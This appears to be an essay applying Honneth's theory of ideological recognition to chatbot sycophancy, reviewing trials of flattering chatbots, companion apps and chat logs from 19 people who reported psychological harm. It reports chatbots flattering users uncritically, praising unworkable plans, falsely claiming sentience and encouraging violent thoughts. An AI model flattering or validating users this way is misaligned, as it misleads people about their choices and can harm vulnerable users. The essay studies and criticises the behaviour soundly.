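People mostly want to feel valued by other people rather than by chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 adults what they would hope to get from talking over a personal problem. Esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, was more important to those asked about a conversation with someone close to them than to those asked about a chatbot (d = 0.64). Yet when another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, those with the flattering version reported more esteem support than those with the neutral one (d = 0.73). They didn't find the flattering chatbot's practical advice more informative.

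To see whether this feeling lasts, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics that involved something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could easily have done harm.

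People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and felt more understood by it. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Little changed outside the conversations. Compared with people who had used the neutral chatbot, they did not rate themselves higher against the average person (d = 0.06), and their intellectual humility was no different (d = 0.01). They also did not feel more understood by other people or report better emotional well-being. They rated themselves slightly higher against particular people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

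Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots led people to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They measured this after brief conversations, so the boost may fade. The studies also cover different topics and compare different chatbots, which could explain the discrepancy just as well.

Neither study measured self-esteem quite in Honneth's sense. A person can be confident that others will value her achievements without thinking herself cleverer than her neighbours. The question about feeling understood by other people comes somewhat closer, and flattery had no detectable effect on people's answers. A trial of this size would probably have found a large change in people's view of themselves after three weeks, but it could have missed a small change or one that takes a year.

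The trial did find a possible harm to people's relations with others. On a seven-point scale, participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction, though that does not prove that one caused the other. A separate experiment with 592 people also suggests such harm. After one conversation with the flattering chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem (d = 0.18), and felt less need to discuss it further (d = 0.26).

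The effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the trial, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. It is also unclear who is most at risk. The strength of participants' social networks made no detectable difference to the trial's main outcomes, which included how much they turned to the chatbot for advice, although one might expect flattery to matter most to people with few friends.

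### Going back to the chatbot

People generally like being flattered by a chatbot. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot's competence 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more, and were about 13% more willing to ask it similar questions again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

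This preference matters partly because, as with the GPT-4o update, a flattering model can look like the better product in a company's own figures. It also affects whom people turn to for advice. Over the three-week trial, participants with the flattering chatbot came to prefer advice from friends and family over the chatbot's by a margin 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than participants with the neutral one. Someone who has just been told she is right has more reason to trust the adviser who said so, and will take her next problem to an adviser that is unlikely to correct her.

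But people don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were, if anything, less inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues had compared approval with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount. The results are compatible if people like roughly as much flattery as commercial chatbots already give them. Market pressure would then tend to keep flattery at its present level.

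Liking a chatbot is also different from being attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that try to build a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, simulating emotion and describing experiences they claim to have had. This behaviour overlaps with flattery but is not the same. The researchers adjusted the strength of the behaviour inside the model to create five versions, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

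At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the cold and formal ones. By the twentieth conversation, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points, but a difference in attachment grew from week to week. Averaged over the month, people were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended. Moderately friendly versions produced the most liking and the most attachment. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. They conclude that short-term ratings, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like such chatbots in the long run.

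The four-week and three-week trials had different results on whether people felt understood. Flattered participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood, while participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood over time, especially with the friendlier versions. The chatbots and the conversations differed, so it is hard to say why.

Repeated use of a chatbot can change people's attitudes on its own. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot drew on personal information about some of them and had none about the others. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. A trial of a flattering chatbot therefore needs a comparison group that uses a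 non-flattering one. Without it, researchers could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for the effect of flattery.

This problem limits what we can learn from a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compares different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of task. Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. Each change was 0.02 in the statistical model. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers caution that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

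People who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, according to the summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). This does not show that long conversations caused the loneliness, since lonely people may have talked more. The trial also did not vary how much the chatbot flattered, so it did not directly test the effects of sycophancy. The same summary describes an earlier study that followed new users of the companion app Replika for twelve weeks, but its survey results concern what people discussed with the app.

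### Nineteen people who reported harm

The most serious reports come from outside the experiments. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained conversations from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Another talked to a chatbot about supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics and then tried to found a church.

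The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The researchers defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the researchers (0.57) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.61), on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

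Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. They coded 37.5% as ascribing grand significance to the user, and 21.2% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship.

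These figures don't measure how common such harm is. Many of the 19 came from a support group, others had already appeared in the press, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The percentages are also based on messages rather than people, so a few users with very long logs could account for much of the total.

The logs also cannot prove that flattery caused the delusions. A chatbot may have led someone into a false belief, or someone who already held it may have drawn agreement out of the chatbot, and both may have happened in the same conversation. There is no comparison group either. In the ELEPHANT tests, chatbots validated users in most of their replies to ordinary requests for advice, so a high rate of sycophancy would not by itself set these conversations apart. The talk of grand significance seems more unusual, but checking this would require applying the same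 codes to the logs of people who came to no harm.

Other studies have found that chatbots can help people who are unwell. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Still, the 19 logs show that chatbots kept affirming some users who needed someone to disagree with them. The logs also record far heavier use than the flattery trial, whose participants had twelve conversations of at most twenty turns each. The trial's reassuring results on self-image and well-being may therefore not apply to someone who exchanges thousands of messages with a chatbot.

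## Is a chatbot's praise recognition at all?

Flattered users feel better understood by a chatbot, but it doesn't follow that anyone has recognised them. This matters for Honneth's concept because ideological recognition seems to be a kind of recognition. If the reply to the dog groomer isn't recognition, it may be too empty to be ideological, like a parrot's compliments.

Honneth doesn't discuss machines in his essay on ideology, so applying it to chatbots takes some interpretation. He requires that recognition have affirmation as its main purpose, show in conduct, and respond to qualities the person really has. We must also decide who might be doing the recognising. The obvious candidate is the model that writes the reply, but it could also be the company that trains and runs the model, or the public, whose words and standards the model has learned.

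### Purpose and conduct

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to calling a chatbot sycophantic because the word suggests that it flatters on purpose. In ancient Athens a *sykophantes* was an informer or malicious accuser. The meaning later shifted to deceiver and then to flatterer, but the word always referred to a person acting for a reason. They argue that language models have no interests and seek nobody's favour. They would call a model "complacent" if it tends to let users' claims stand, and would keep "sycophantic" for people, such as executives who use an agreeable model to keep customers comfortable.

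Germani and Spitale are right to look for motives among the developers, but "complacency" isn't clearly a better word than "sycophancy". Complacency in a person is also a state of mind, and it describes a failure to object. The groomer's chatbot did more than that when it wrote, unprompted, that she had the instincts of a real founder. Engineers define sycophancy by what a model writes, so they can use the term without assuming a motive.

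Honneth's condition does depend on purpose. If the model has no purposes, it cannot have the purpose of affirming her. One might grant it a thin purpose, such as producing the sort of answer that training rewarded, but then the affirmation is a by-product, as it is for Honneth's chess player, who mainly wants a game.

Conduct is less of an obstacle than one might expect. A chatbot in conversation can do little except write, but writing a reply is a way of treating someone. This chatbot called the woman a founder and then gave her tips on painting the van. A lender who took her for a founder would ask about the forty dogs. If the chatbot had done the division and suggested ten dogs a day at a higher price, it would have gone some way towards treating her as a founder, even without a compliment.

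### Does the praise depend on the work?

On the response model, praise counts as recognition only if it responds to a value the recipient already has. For esteem, one can check this by working out how much the recipient learns from the praise.

Suppose a writer has no idea whether her essay is good and puts the chances at even. A chatbot praises 95% of good essays and 90% of poor ones, while a human reader praises 70% of good essays and 20% of poor ones. (All four figures are invented.) With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a praised essay is good:

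P(good, given praise) = g / (g + p)

g is the share of good essays that receive praise, and p is the share of poor essays that receive it. The rule gives 0.95/1.85 for the chatbot and 0.70/0.90 for the reader. The last column applies the same rule to the essays that receive no praise.

| | Praises good essays | Praises poor essays | Chance of a good essay after praise | Chance after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
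| Chatbot | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Reader | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

The chatbot praises more of the good writers than the reader does, but its praise gives them almost no information. If about 23 such chatbots judged independently, their compliments together would be as informative as one from the reader. It is more informative when the chatbot doesn't praise an essay, but few writers will see that happen.

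A writer who assumes the chatbot is as discerning as the reader will put the chance that she has written well at 78%, when the evidence supports 51%. People seem to make this mistake, since participants in the quarrel experiments called the flattering chatbot objective and fair. How close a real chatbot comes to the invented one depends on the task. A model that tells whichever party to a conflict is asking that they did nothing wrong comes close, but the same model may be quite discerning about algebra.

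Responsiveness is not enough for recognition, because a bathroom scale responds accurately to weight but doesn't esteem anyone. Love and legal respect don't depend on merit, so the calculation is an objection only to the idea that a chatbot can give esteem.

An unreviewed preprint from 2026 about AI companions sets a stricter standard. It uses the term "manufactured recognition" for output that has the form of recognition but responds to features of a user's behaviour and not to the user as a person. Its proposed test is whether the system treats "behavioural twins", users whose behaviour looks alike to it, in the same way. This seems too strict as a test of recognition, because a pen friend who knows two people only through identical letters would also give them the same answer. A more useful test for esteem would change the quality of the work while keeping the author's hopes the same,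 and then change the hopes while keeping the work the same. If the praise changes with the hopes, it is not a response to the work. The preprint also conjectures that long use of companions erodes people's capacity to recognise others.

### Praise from something that cannot refuse it

Philosophers who write about chatbots and recognition mostly deny that a model can recognise anyone. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, starts from a study in which medical professionals compared a chatbot's and doctors' answers to 195 health questions from Reddit without knowing who had written each one. They rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic. Kreitmair thinks this shows only that chatbots can write what an empathetic doctor would write.

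Kreitmair imagines a 63-year-old patient, Mrs Miller, who has had chest pains and fainting spells but wants to put off a heart test. Her son has a new baby, his father is dead, and she has booked a flight to visit them. Her cardiologist asks about the family, says she understands, and still advises against waiting. Kreitmair counts this as recognition because the doctor lets Mrs Miller's reasons matter to her own recommendation, which doesn't require the doctor to agree with Mrs Miller.

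Kreitmair contrasts this with Linda, a chatbot that Hippocratic AI offers for calling heart patients after they leave hospital. In the company's demonstration, Linda asks an actor playing a patient about his grandchildren and his dog's breed, while captions describe this as building rapport and expressing empathy. Kreitmair calls this "as-if recognition". She argues that patients are entitled to expect real recognition in a clinic, and that giving them an imitation is like showing a pot plant a photograph of a sunny lake. She would allow chatbots that answer factual medical questions without a human face or small talk.

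In her view, real recognition must be voluntary and mutual, and it requires a capacity for consciousness. The first two requirements can be assessed without deciding whether machines can be conscious. She defends voluntariness against the objection that some patients prefer chatbots because they fear a therapist's judgment. She replies that part of what a counsellor gives is acceptance, which is possible only if the counsellor could also disapprove. Linda cannot offer acceptance because it is unable to disapprove of anyone.

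Part of this argument holds without any premise about free will. The groomer learns something from praise only if a worse plan might not have received it, and this depends on how the model behaves. A model that regularly criticised bad plans would meet this condition, although Kreitmair would still deny that its criticism was an act of judgment.

Kreitmair's requirement of mutuality is harder to reconcile with Honneth. She points out that nobody can wrong Linda by insulting it, and concludes that the patient, like Hegel's master, is seeking recognition from something that lacks the standing to give it. But nobody can wrong a pay scale either, and Honneth thinks a pay scale can express what workers are worth. Her conditions may rule out recognition by the model, but they would also rule out much of what Honneth means by institutional recognition.

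Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, use the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect to examine what users do to themselves when they treat a chatbot as an equal. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without arguing that this would make the world better. The demand makes sense only if he can understand your right to make it, so by making it you treat him as a fellow member of the moral community. This kind of respect must be mutual. If you grant it to something that cannot return it, you give it authority over you and get none in exchange, which is a form of submission.

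Van der Rijt and colleagues use the example of Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. Having to heed the horse's opinions would have humiliated the senators. Nobody could mistake a horse for a colleague, but chatbots produce the outward signs of respect so well that people can easily make that mistake. Van der Rijt and colleagues see no harm in asking a chatbot for the weather forecast. They object to asking one to revise a weekly schedule so that work doesn't crowd out family and friends, because the answer depends on a view of what counts as neglecting family and friends. Complaining to a chatbot goes wrong in a similar way. The customer may get the refund, but she is also asking for a sincere admission that the company has wronged her, which a chatbot can't give.

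They do not discuss flattery, but their argument extends naturally to it. Someone who takes pride in a compliment treats its source as a judge of her worth, which is a mistake if the source can't hold any view of it.

How far this applies to the groomer depends on how she regards the chatbot. A chess player may rely on a computer's evaluation of her opening without granting it moral authority, and the groomer could use the chatbot's assessment of her plan in the same way. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that treating a chatbot as an elaborate search engine may reduce the problem, but they doubt that people can keep doing so when it talks like a person. They also hold that companion chatbots violate users' dignity even when they relieve loneliness, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is a failure of self-respect. That is a harsh judgment of lonely people, and a reader who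 doesn't already believe in duties to oneself has little reason to accept it.

*Digital loneliness* (Jacobs, 2024) is closer to Honneth and less severe. Jacobs treats loneliness as a symptom of disturbed recognition. Recognition may be lacking, as when others neglect someone, or false, as when they value her only as a means. AI companions supply "the perfect illusion of recognition". Their uncritical approval is always available and may soothe someone others have ignored, but she is still isolated and, in effect, talking to herself. Jacobs would therefore use companions like a plaster cast, for a few weeks, to help people back into contact with others.

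Jacobs also concedes that if people feel loved, respected or truly seen by a companion, one can accept pragmatically that it may sometimes offer them recognition, though this would not mean that they had found a place in society. The comparison with talking to oneself fits a model that restates the groomer's own hopes in better prose. It fits less well when a chatbot tells a user something she didn't know, as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment on economic decisions apparently did.

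### The company

No employee of the company reads the groomer's business plan, but the company could still recognise her through the chatbot, because institutions can recognise people through machines. When a woman passes her driving test, the licensing authority recognises her as fit to drive by issuing a licence that a machine prints. This is recognition because people set a standard, an examiner checked that she met it, and the police and insurers will treat her accordingly. The groomer's compliment lacks the standard and the check, since nobody at the company decided what makes a business plan exceptional or arranged for hers to be tested.

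Honneth allows that an organisation's routines can express recognition as a side effect, which gives some support to the company reading. A chatbot company's routines include training on ratings, giving the model standing instructions, and testing it before a release. The company treats users as adults who can bear bad news if it trains the model to point out serious flaws even when they will rate the answer lower, and as customers to please if it lets their ratings push the model towards approval.

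Honneth's allowance therefore supports part of the company reading. A company can recognise or misrecognise its users as a group without anybody intending it. But it does not esteem the groomer's plan, because the same routine would have produced much the same compliment for a different plan. The compliment reads like a personal verdict but comes from a general policy of approval. Honneth's "entrepreneurs" also received general praise, but an employee could hardly fail to notice that his colleagues had the same title, whereas the groomer cannot see what the chatbot tells other people.

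The condition about purpose also causes trouble for the company. A company that makes its chatbot warm probably wants people to find it useful and keep paying for it. Honneth's strict rule would then exclude its affirmation from recognition, though he doesn't apply the rule to pay scales. A company that kept a flattering model because flattery brings people back would fit Jacobs's category of false recognition, since it would value its users as a means. Germani and Spitale reserve the word "sycophantic" for the same case. Neither description fits a company that flatters its users by accident and corrects the fault when it finds out.

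### The public

The model learned the phrase "real founder" from text that many people wrote, and the compliment is pleasant because those people admire founders. Van der Rijt and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a chatbot incorporates attitudes at most in the sense that its text reflects the dominant attitudes in its training data, within limits that developers impose. One could therefore understand its praise as a kind of public opinion.

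*Geist in the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that when people confront AI, they recognise something of their own heritage in distorted form. It tentatively adds "nonconscious recognition" to Honneth's three forms of love, rights and esteem, while admitting that the phrase seems contradictory. Unlike Honneth's response model, the new term leaves open what would make an instance of such recognition correct or mistaken.

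The public sets the standard for calling someone a "founder", but it has not applied that standard to the groomer, because the people who admire founders have not seen her plan. If a chatbot had learned accurately how lenders, customers and other groomers judge a plan, it could still forecast the esteem she could expect from them. That forecast would not be recognition either, but it would be useful to her before she gave up her job. Preference training can distort it, because the people who rate the chatbot's answers are not the ones who would lend her money.

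### If the user takes it for recognition

None of the three candidates clearly esteems the groomer. This may not matter, because ideological praise works through what its recipients believe. If she believes a competent judge has called her a founder, she may quit her job because of it, whoever or whatever wrote the words.

Some people do experience a chatbot's affirmation as recognition. Users of AI companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions made them feel seen and understood, and became better at validating them over time. One woman turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree with her. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had become more confident and keener on company in general, but couldn't say whether this came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through psychological problems.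 Such interviews don't show how many people have this experience.

Another theory defines recognition by its effect. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, argues that recognition between people and technology need not be mutual, drawing on the philosophers Arto Laitinen and Rosalie Waelen. In a passage Juchniewicz quotes, Waelen writes that all that matters is "the effect the system has on the person's self-development", whether or not people think the technology can recognise them. Taken literally, this would make a horoscope a form of recognition whenever it changed how someone saw herself.

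Laitinen's own notion, "adequate regard", is more demanding than that. It doesn't require mutuality, so people can show adequate regard for an animal or a work of art, but they must still be responding to features that matter morally or in some similar way. A chatbot that praises good and poor essays almost equally fails even this requirement. Kreitmair, who discusses Laitinen in a note, thinks chatbots are unlikely to be able to provide adequate regard at all.

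Believing that one has been recognised does not turn praise into recognition on other accounts either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*, Ikäheimo requires both that someone actually recognise a person and that the person judge the recogniser capable of it. A user who trusts a chatbot's praise meets only the second requirement.

But Honneth's own examples suggest that praise may not have to be genuine recognition to work as ideology. The slaveholder who praised his servant presumably wanted obedience, and the states that celebrated brave soldiers wanted men to enlist. On a strict reading of the condition about purpose, neither was recognising anyone, yet Honneth treats both as cases of ideological recognition. Either he applies the condition loosely, or praise can count as ideological recognition if its recipients have good reason to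 believe it is genuine. A test that excluded chatbots for lacking the right motive would also exclude the slaveholder.

The first of the fallback's two limits is that people can enjoy praise without believing it. *In praise of empathic AI* cites evidence that people may benefit from expressions of empathy that they believe are simulated, much as viewers become absorbed in a fictional television character. Honneth made a related point about advertising, which he thought does not affect people's conduct as long as they treat it as fiction. A man may enjoy a companion's admiration without thinking himself any more admirable. This may be one reason participants in the three-week flattery trial felt better understood by the chatbot but did not rate themselves higher against the average person. The fallback is strongest for users who ask for a judgment and take the answer to be honest, as the groomer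 did.

Believing praise is also not enough to make it ideological. If a man mistakes his bank's form letter to "valued customers" for a personal tribute, his pride doesn't make the letter ideological. Honneth had in mind praise that reaches many people, appeals to values they share, and has institutions behind it. A company that runs a flattering chatbot for millions of users can supply praise on this pattern, and each user's trust makes it effective, but neither requires the model to recognise anybody. A hobbyist who trained a small model to praise him and came to believe it would be deceiving only himself, with no institution behind the praise.

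## Does chatbot flattery fit Honneth's account of ideology?

A chatbot's praise could work as ideology even if nobody really recognises the user, provided she has reason to take it for recognition. For praise to count as ideological, Honneth also requires that it be positive, credible and perhaps contrastive, that it make people take on burdens willingly, and that it have no prospect of material fulfilment. Nobody seems to have published an application of these conditions to chatbots, so applying them one by one has to rest on its own arguments. Jacobs draws on Honneth's work on reification (the treatment of people as things), while Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis without citing Honneth.

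### Is the praise positive and contrastive?

Much sycophancy isn't positive in Honneth's sense. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot gives way, it has said nothing about his worth. If he writes that he is a failure and the chatbot agrees, the reply could count as sycophantic under the rule proposed by Li and colleagues, because it moves towards his view of himself. But it gives him no pride that might motivate him to take on a task. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar fault when it validated users' doubts.

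Reassurance is positive but hardly contrastive. Honneth thinks ideological praise makes people feel distinguished, whereas telling a tired mother that anyone would feel as she does comforts her by treating her as ordinary. Reassurance, one of the most common forms of flattery, may therefore be a poor candidate for ideology. "You clearly have the instincts of a real founder" is a better candidate because it sets the dog groomer apart from her colleagues in the office and from everyone who thought of leaving but stayed.

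Honneth asks whether people can experience themselves as distinguished, and the groomer may be able to, even though the chatbot probably says something similar to many other people with business plans and so doesn't really set her apart. Honneth's "creative entrepreneurs" all received the same title, which contrasted them with the wage-worker of the past. The groomer can draw a similar contrast with the employee she has been until now. While she sees only the chatbot's reply to her, she may also feel that it has singled her out.

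A user could easily lose the impression that the praise distinguishes her. Users who posted their conversations in April 2025 let others see how freely the chatbot praised poor ideas. If every compliment came with a note of how many similar plans had received the same one, few people would feel distinguished for long. Chatbot praise therefore meets this condition only while users don't compare replies. But Honneth qualified the condition with a "perhaps", so chatbot praise could fail it and still fit his account of ideology.

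### Can people believe praise from a machine?

Calling someone with a business plan a founder meets both parts of Honneth's condition about the content of credible praise, because the compliment is relevant to the plan and many people now admire founders. A chatbot can also adapt its vocabulary to the user. Honneth thought that praise for an outdated role would fail because society's values had changed, but in a private conversation the praise only has to match what one person values. The same model can praise one woman's business sense and another's devotion to housework, and each may find it credible.

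People are wary of advertisements largely because they doubt the advertiser's motives. Someone watching a car advertisement knows that the manufacturer wants to sell her a car. Chatbot users know that a machine wrote the praise, but this knowledge may weaken their doubt about motive. The groomer asked for an opinion, and since no person wrote the reply, she may conclude that nobody had a reason to flatter her. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but not its influence.

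People also respond to chatbots in ways that conflict with what they believe. Muldoon and Parke explain this with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that persists against one's better knowledge, as when someone hesitates to step onto a glass floor she knows is safe. Van der Rijt and colleagues think developers seem to encourage such responses deliberately. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that many teenagers treated chatbots as real companions, and that some felt guilt, grief or obligation towards them. Because these young people chose to write about their use on Reddit, their accounts show that such feelings occur but not how often.

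Expecting flattery doesn't reliably cancel its effect either. In *Intimate Strangers by Design*, the participant who mentioned AI's ready affirmation had still become more confident, though perhaps for other reasons. Another used a companion to put feelings about identity and ethics into words, and gained a firmer sense of "this is how I identify". That may be useful reflection, but it also means the chatbot helped form the views by which this person would later judge its praise.

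The reservation seems to hold best when people treat a conversation as fiction. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, notes that users can try out idealised versions of themselves or play different characters, and Jacobs suspects that this "as-if" is part of what attracts people to companions. But Leuenberger also thinks that agreeable companions can make users more confident and can encourage self-delusion, since a companion has only the user's account and can't check it against other sources. She bases this argument on the products' design and doesn't measure these effects.

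People may also doubt general compliments but not a verdict they have asked for on a particular matter. That would explain why flattery changed how people judged their quarrels but not how they rated themselves.

### What do flattered users go along with?

For Honneth, even credible praise is ideological only if it leads people to take on tasks or roles. The best-documented effect of chatbot flattery is that people want to keep using the chatbot, as in the quarrel experiments.

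The evidence on payment is weaker. Muldoon and Parke report that many companion apps are free at first and then charge for extras such as romantic content or a richer personality, so a company can earn more as a user grows attached. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. At those rates, someone who chats for two hours a day brings in about $22 a year, or about $110 with advertising. With so little revenue per user, a company needs many users or very long conversations.

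Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots. They report that more than 90% of the apps sold user data to third parties, and that one collected information about sexual health and prescribed medication. None of this shows that flattery itself made anyone pay or disclose more. To find out, researchers would have to vary the flattery and keep the rest of the product the same. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, at least has separate categories for replies that endorse the user's framing against common norms and replies that try to keep the user talking after answering the question.

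Using a product is also a mild form of submission, since a subscriber can cancel, while the soldier in Honneth's example risked his life. Users do perform one small task for the company, because OpenAI has used their thumbs-up ratings in training, and flattered users presumably give more of them. But calling this a social role would be too loose a use of the term.

A work role would fit Honneth's concept much better, but there seems to be no study of whether chatbot praise makes people accept a worse job, take on unpaid care or become self-employed. The way sycophancy works also suggests that it doesn't steer people towards any particular role. A chatbot may tell an employee who is proud of his unpaid overtime that his dedication is rare. If he writes instead that his boss exploits him, it may tell him that he deserves better. Churches and parliaments praised women for one role, but a sycophantic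 chatbot agrees with how its users already see themselves, so it will tend to confirm a subordinate role for people who already accept it. If Elizabeth, whose parents praised her for being sweet and obedient, later asked a chatbot whether she was right to give in to her husband, it might well praise her for being patient.

Muldoon and Parke suggest another way companions could support a social role. Companies often give companions traits that stereotypes assign to women, such as docility and constant availability. In a study Muldoon and Parke cite, men on Reddit enjoyed "training" their Replika companions into ideal girlfriends. A man who gets used to such a companion may come to expect the same attention from a human partner. Muldoon and Parke present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened. If it does happen, the burden will fall on the partner, whereas in Honneth's pattern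 the people who receive the praise also carry the burden.

Flattery might also secure compliance less directly, by removing the friction that prompts criticism. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*, an essay from April 2026 that ZNetwork reposted, argues this by drawing on Karl Marx. A worker can find his labour alienating because it does not fit the past and expectations he brings to it. That mismatch causes both his discontent and his wish to change things. A chatbot has no past of its own. It draws on records of other people's lives and tends to repeat the attitudes in them, such as the association of nurses with women and scientists with men. People who let chatbots reflect for them, and even put their grievances into words, may lose the ability to sense that something is wrong. The essay adds that chatbots attract people partly by making them feel like the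 best versions of themselves.

The essay offers little evidence that chatbots leave people less able to feel discontent. It cites an MIT study that found reduced brain activity among regular chatbot users, but brain activity is a poor guide to whether someone can still feel discontent. The argument also links flattery with letting a chatbot do one's thinking, though each can occur without the other. People could hand their thinking over to a blunt chatbot, and a flattering one can fuel users' anger, as GPT-4o did. In the quarrel experiments, the chatbot did not contradict the flattered participants, but they became less willing to make peace, which probably meant more friction with other people.

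A narrower version of the claim has some support. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt less need to discuss their problem further after one conversation with a flattering chatbot. A private grievance usually becomes a political complaint only when people discover that others share it. An employee who gets sympathy from a chatbot every evening may never learn that his colleagues feel the same. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

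### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke come closest to Honneth's idea of a gap between promise and fulfilment. They draw on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's concept of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it. In one of Berlant's examples, people keep striving for upward mobility and pass up changes that would improve their lives. Muldoon and Parke argue that AI companions can have the same effect. Luka markets Replika as "the AI companion who cares". Replika cannot care, and the time and feeling that users give it may keep them from people who could.

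The process starts with affirmation, which makes users feel valued, so they return and grow more attached. Yet only they can get hurt, and the company can change the companion whenever it likes. When Luka briefly removed erotic role-play from Replika in early 2023, some users were so distressed that Reddit moderators felt they had to post suicide prevention advice. Users who find a companion easier than people may also stop practising the skills that friendship requires, which makes the companion harder to leave. Muldoon and Parke call the result an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", because a company that offers to relieve loneliness can profit from prolonging it. They especially criticise Luka for aiming advertisements at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma.

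Muldoon and Parke describe the promise of companionship as structurally impossible to keep, for both technical and economic reasons. A chatbot companion has no needs that a user could meet, no body, and no experience of what the user describes. Social reform would not change that in the present products, so the dominant order does not produce this gap. The economic argument fits Honneth's test much better. They say that public investment in mental health services and community life is declining, and that companies sell companions to people who lack both. A subscription treats loneliness as a private problem, whereas rebuilding those services would treat it as a shared one. The customer receives signs of care without the conditions in which others could actually care for her.

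Their article is theoretical and relies on other people's studies, app reviews and advertisements. They acknowledge research in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness, and they accept that the process does not affect every user. They exclude general-purpose chatbots because they consider the financial incentives behind them "markedly different". OpenAI's test of advertisements in ChatGPT may narrow that difference. But the groomer wanted an opinion on a business, not a friend, so her case needs its own analysis.

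### The grooming plan

The reply to the groomer implies that her plan will work, that other people will treat her as a founder, and that she has just received a competent judgment. Different people would have to fulfill each of these promises.

The original plan could not work under any economic system, because twelve minutes per dog is too little time. If she gives up her job and the business fails within a month, the chatbot has misled her badly, but no institution has withheld anything that would have saved the plan. The most obvious fault in the case is therefore not ideological by Honneth's test.

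Suppose she does the division herself and cuts the number to ten dogs a day. She has forty-eight minutes for each dog, but at the planned price her income would be only a quarter of what she had expected. So she raises the price, checks that enough local owners would pay it, and budgets for insurance. The chatbot now tells her, correctly, that she has a sound plan and the makings of a founder. Whether Honneth's gap appears depends on what happens next.

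| Plan | What stops her | Is the praise excessive? | Is there a structural gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty dogs a day | The arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Ten dogs a day | The van breaks down in the first week | No | No, this is bad luck |
| Ten dogs a day | The bank takes three months to approve a loan | No | No, this is a delay |
| Ten dogs a day | Banks lend only to people who own property | No | Yes, if the economic order depends on lending in this way |

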